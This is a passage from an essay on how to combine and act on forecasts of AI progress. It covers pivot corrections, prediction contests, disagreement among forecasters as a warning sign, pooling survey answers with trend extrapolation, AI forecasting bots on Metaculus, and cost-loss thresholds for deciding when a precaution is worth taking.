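The comparison with forecasting is limited because nobody yet knows what AI will do in 2028, whereas some people do know the capital of Pennsylvania. For forecasts, the method can be expected to give only the answer best supported by the available evidence. It can also promote a fashionable mistake. If three of the ten experts believe the same exaggerated rumour, and the rest don't know how far it has spread, the rumour will make "yes" surprisingly popular without good evidence for it.

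Related methods work with numbers instead of votes. Each person gives a forecast and predicts the average of everyone else's. If f is the mean forecast and g is the mean prediction, then

minimal pivot = f + (f − g)
neutral pivot = f + 2(f − g)

Suppose the seven people at 2% expect the others to average 5%, and the three at 60% expect 20%. The average of these predictions, g, is 9.5%, so the minimal pivot raises the mean forecast from 19.4% to 29.3%, and the neutral pivot raises it to 39.2%. The idea is that people with private knowledge partly realise that others lack it, so their own forecasts move further than their predictions of the average. The gap between the two shows whether that knowledge supports a higher or lower forecast.

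In *Neutral Pivoting*, Rilling (2024) tested the neutral pivot on twelve datasets, covering calorie counts, grocery prices, biased coins, basketball games and trivia. It beat the simple mean on all twelve and was the best of seven methods on eight. It is still a cautious correction. In Rilling's model, the ideal multiple of (f − g) is 1/(pw), where p is the share of people with private knowledge and w is the weight that knowledge deserves in their forecasts. Laboratory staff made up 8% of LEAP's experts. If they were the people with private knowledge, and it deserved half the weight in their forecasts, the ideal multiple would be 25, whereas the neutral pivot uses two. But a multiple of 25 would also magnify the effect of careless answers.

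Laboratory staff may also be a hard case, because colleagues who have seen the same unreleased model share the same extra information. In Rilling's coin experiments where the better-informed people had all seen the same extra tosses, the neutral pivot reduced the typical error only from 9.3 to 8.5, a difference that could be due to chance.

These methods require only one extra survey question. The XPT collected both participants' own forecasts and their predictions of other people's. LEAP's question about slow, moderate or rapid progress had panelists predict only how the panel would vote, so nobody can apply either correction to it.

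### Contests for the best forecast

A contest with a single prize can also reveal private views, because an entrant who agrees with everyone else would have to share it. Suppose nine people have entered a contest about one unlikely event. Anyone who says 2% will lose to somebody who says 1% if the event doesn't happen, so the doubters race each other down to 0%. A tenth entrant believes the chance is q. Joining the others wins a tenth of the prize if nothing happens, while standing apart wins the whole prize if the event occurs. Standing apart is better when

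q > (1 − q)/10

which is true once q exceeds about 9%. In an ordinary survey she would have said 10% and disappeared into the average.

But she has no reason to say 10% in the contest. A rival might also depart from the majority, and if the event happens the higher number wins, so her best entry is 100%. The organisers learn that somebody takes the event seriously, but they can't learn its probability from entries that are all 0% or 100%. Such contests are best for finding people whose reasons are worth hearing, while a proper scoring rule is still the way to collect probabilities. Scoring entrants over many questions reduces the distortion. Metaculus ranks the entrants in its contest for AI forecasters by their total score over about 300 questions, so an entrant who always said 100% would fall far behind.

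### Separate groups and rising disagreement

A survey can also report forecasts separately for groups that may know different things. The XPT's experts gave Olympiad gold an 8.6% chance and its superforecasters 2.3%. Someone who would act at 5% would have acted on the experts' forecast but not on the superforecasters'. The average, just under 5.5%, hides this disagreement. But always following the group that expects faster progress would be a mistake, as the XPT's climate questions showed.

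Showing the spread of answers within a group has much the same effect. In ESPAI's 2023 survey, the median respondent who was asked for a probability gave a 10% chance of HLMI within ten years. In the raw answers that Adamczewski published, about 15% of respondents gave at least 50%. A minister who saw both figures would know that roughly one researcher in seven thought HLMI was at least as likely as not by 2033.

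Changes in the spread of forecasts may also give warning. If ten people all say 2% and one then moves to 60%, the median stays the same, but the standard deviation rises from zero to 17 percentage points. It reaches 27 points when three people have moved and peaks at 29 when five have. The standard deviation therefore rises most when the first few people change their minds, which is when a warning is most valuable.

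Economic data only partly support using disagreement among forecasters as an early warning. Jonas Dovern, Ulrich Fritsche and Jiri Slacalek found in 2012 that disagreement about growth in the G7 countries rises strongly during recessions. A rise that comes during a recession doesn't give advance warning of it, and may only mean that some forecasters have updated and others haven't. In a 2010 study of inflation forecasts, Robert Rich and Joseph Tracy found mixed support for treating disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Forecasters can all be unsure and still give similar forecasts, or give very different ones because each is confident.

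One eccentric forecaster affects the spread of forecasts as much as one well-informed forecaster. If everybody reads the same news and they revise their forecasts together, the consensus can change completely without any rise in disagreement. A growing spread is a good reason to ask the forecasters with the most extreme views what they have seen, but it doesn't show how likely a turning point is.

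### Adding trends and indicators to opinion

Opinion surveys can miss information that is already public. The standard example is the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Short-term rates are usually lower, and when they rise above long-term rates, investors often expect the economy to weaken and the central bank to cut rates in response. The Rudebusch and Williams model used only this gap and beat professional forecasters three and four quarters ahead. The professionals did better on the current quarter, for which they had fresh data. Researchers had been publishing evidence of the gap's predictive value for about two decades, and Rudebusch and Williams concluded that forecasters still gave it too little weight.

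Models don't always beat people. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) examined more than ten thousand sets of predictions from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The pooled forecast missed by about 20% on average, compared with 31% for a standard statistical model that extrapolates from past values. People did better across ordinary quarters, but the interest-rate model was better at predicting recessions well in advance. That model can also give false alarms, as when short-term rates rose above long-term ones in late 2022 and no recession followed in 2023 or 2024.

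The nearest equivalent for AI is to pool survey answers with a trend. The trend deserves weight because the XPT's forecasters failed to beat simple extrapolation. The scale used for averaging matters a great deal, and benchmark scores should be averaged as log-odds and time horizons as doublings. For the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2026, averaging Todd's 32% and the trend's 59% in log-odds gives 45%. The best score had already reached 94% by September, so pooling would have reduced the error in Todd's forecast but not given adequate warning.

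The main advantage of extrapolating a trend is that the forecast can be updated as soon as a new measurement appears. LEAP's median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours. In late April the record was 1.5 hours, and doubling every 131 days would have taken it to 5.8 hours by the end of the year. METR's 8 May result of 3.1 hours for Mythos raises that extrapolation to about 11 hours. The geometric mean of the survey and the trend would have risen from 4.4 to 6.1 hours that day, without a new survey. Keeping the survey in the pool limits the error if one measurement is wrong, and METR's wide error margins suggest that this is possible. The extrapolations assume that 80% horizons grow as fast as the 50% horizons from which METR estimated the 131-day doubling time.

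Conditional questions make a panel's own judgement available faster. In METR's 2025 pilot, superforecasters gave an 8% chance that AI progress would triple in pace before 2029, and 18% if AI outperformed people on month-long research projects. If that happens, the organisers can switch to the 18% at once. They can also check whether the answers fit together. If p is the chance of the early sign and x is the forecast without it, then

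8% = p × 18% + (1 − p) × x

With p at 30%, x should be about 3.7%. Someone who answers 8% whether or not the sign appears either hasn't thought the question through or doesn't consider the sign informative. The weakness of this method is that organisers have to name the signs in advance. A panel in early 2026 could have prepared for a model passing a given time horizon, but would probably not have asked what to conclude from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

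### AI forecasting systems

AI systems can answer hundreds of questions every day, which would remove most of the delay between surveys. They are also now nearly as accurate as skilled people on short-range questions. From January to April 2026, Metaculus ran a tournament in which 173 AI forecasters (bots) competed on 297 questions. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots couldn't see their answers. Metaculus compared the pooled forecast of the leading bots with that of the professionals, using a score on which zero means equal performance. The bots scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025.

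The best bot scored −4.51 by itself. Teams of two to ten bots did better, scoring around −2, but results got worse as teams grew from ten to about 50. The weaker bots added more error than information, whereas the ten professionals were all good, and nine of them beat every individual bot.

The questions covered subjects such as Tesla's deliveries and OpenAI's plans to sell shares, and all had answers by May, so the near-parity is little evidence about turning points. Metaculus's own bots could be biased against predicting such turns. Their standard instructions say that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. That is sound advice for most questions, but dozens of bots that all follow it will share an error when the world changes fast. None of these bots reached the top ten in 2026, and other entrants wrote their own instructions.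 Warren Hatch of Good Judgment objects more broadly that when data are sparse and conditions are changing, "machines are backward looking by definition." Trend lines are also backward looking, and the forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis suggest that people often are too.

An organiser could test for this bias cheaply by giving half the bots the usual instructions and the other half the same instructions without the advice about the status quo. Both groups would forecast the same AI milestones every week. After a year or two, the organiser could check whether the second group had raised its probabilities sooner than the first before real turning points, and how many extra false alarms it had given.

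### When a forecast should trigger action

Whatever method produced it, a probability becomes a warning only when somebody has a reason to act on it. Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L, which would otherwise occur with probability p. Acting costs C for certain, and not acting costs pL on average, so acting is better when

p > C / L

If the precaution costs a tenth of the loss, the threshold for taking it is 10%, and the ten people's answers lead to opposite decisions depending on how they are combined.

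| Method | Forecast | Act at 10%? |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2% | No |
| Mean after dropping three from each end | 2% | No |
| Squared odds, measured from 50% | 5.5% | No |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.9% | No |
| Mean after dropping one from each end | 16.5% | Yes |
| Mean | 19.4% | Yes |
| Neutral pivot | 39% | Yes |
| Squared odds, measured from a 5% base rate | 52% | Yes |

If the mean forecast of 19.4% is well calibrated, about 81 of every 100 such warnings will be false alarms. Suppose each precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 10 if the event occurs. Acting on all 100 warnings then costs 100 and prevents losses of 194, so the precautions are worthwhile even though about four out of five turn out to be unnecessary. If the event follows only 5% of such warnings, the precautions still cost 100 but prevent losses of only 50. If a precaution prevents only half the loss, the threshold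 for acting rises from 10% to 20%, and the 19.4% forecast no longer justifies it.

Tetlock and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with hypothetical figures based on tournament results. A superforecaster might catch 50% of events while giving false alarms in 16% of the other cases. Catching 84% of events would raise the false-alarm rate to 50%, and catching 99% would raise it to 90%. For an ordinary forecaster catching the same shares of events, the false-alarm rates are 31%, 67% and 96%. The table shows the net saving compared with never acting, for two sizes of loss, if a turn comes in ten years out of 100 and a precaution costs 1 a year.

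| Forecaster and policy | Turns caught | False alarms | Net saving, loss of 10 | Net saving, loss of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster, sparing | 5 | 14 | 31 | 231 |
| Superforecaster, moderate | 8.4 | 45 | 31 | 367 |
| Superforecaster, eager | 9.9 | 81 | 8 | 404 |
| Ordinary forecaster, sparing | 5 | 28 | 17 | 217 |
| Ordinary forecaster, moderate | 8.4 | 60 | 15 | 351 |
| Ordinary forecaster, eager | 9.9 | 86 | 3 | 399 |
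| No forecaster, act every year | 10 | 90 | 0 | 400 |

When the loss is ten times the cost of the precaution, skill matters a lot. The superforecaster's sparing and moderate policies then save the same amount, although the sparing policy misses half the turns and the moderate one gives three times as many false alarms. When the loss is 50 times the cost, the best policy catches nearly every turn but saves barely more than taking the precaution every year regardless of the forecasts. At that ratio, a company that could prevent a disaster by keeping its security staff on permanent duty might reasonably do so and ignore the forecasts.

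Governments can't afford permanent precautions against every imaginable disaster. Tetlock and colleagues argue that anyone who decides which threats warrant them is already judging probabilities, even if they never state a number. They ask what an American president should have done in late 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised his estimate of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. A precaution that cost a twentieth of the damage it would prevent in a pandemic would have been worth taking at 10% but not at 1%.
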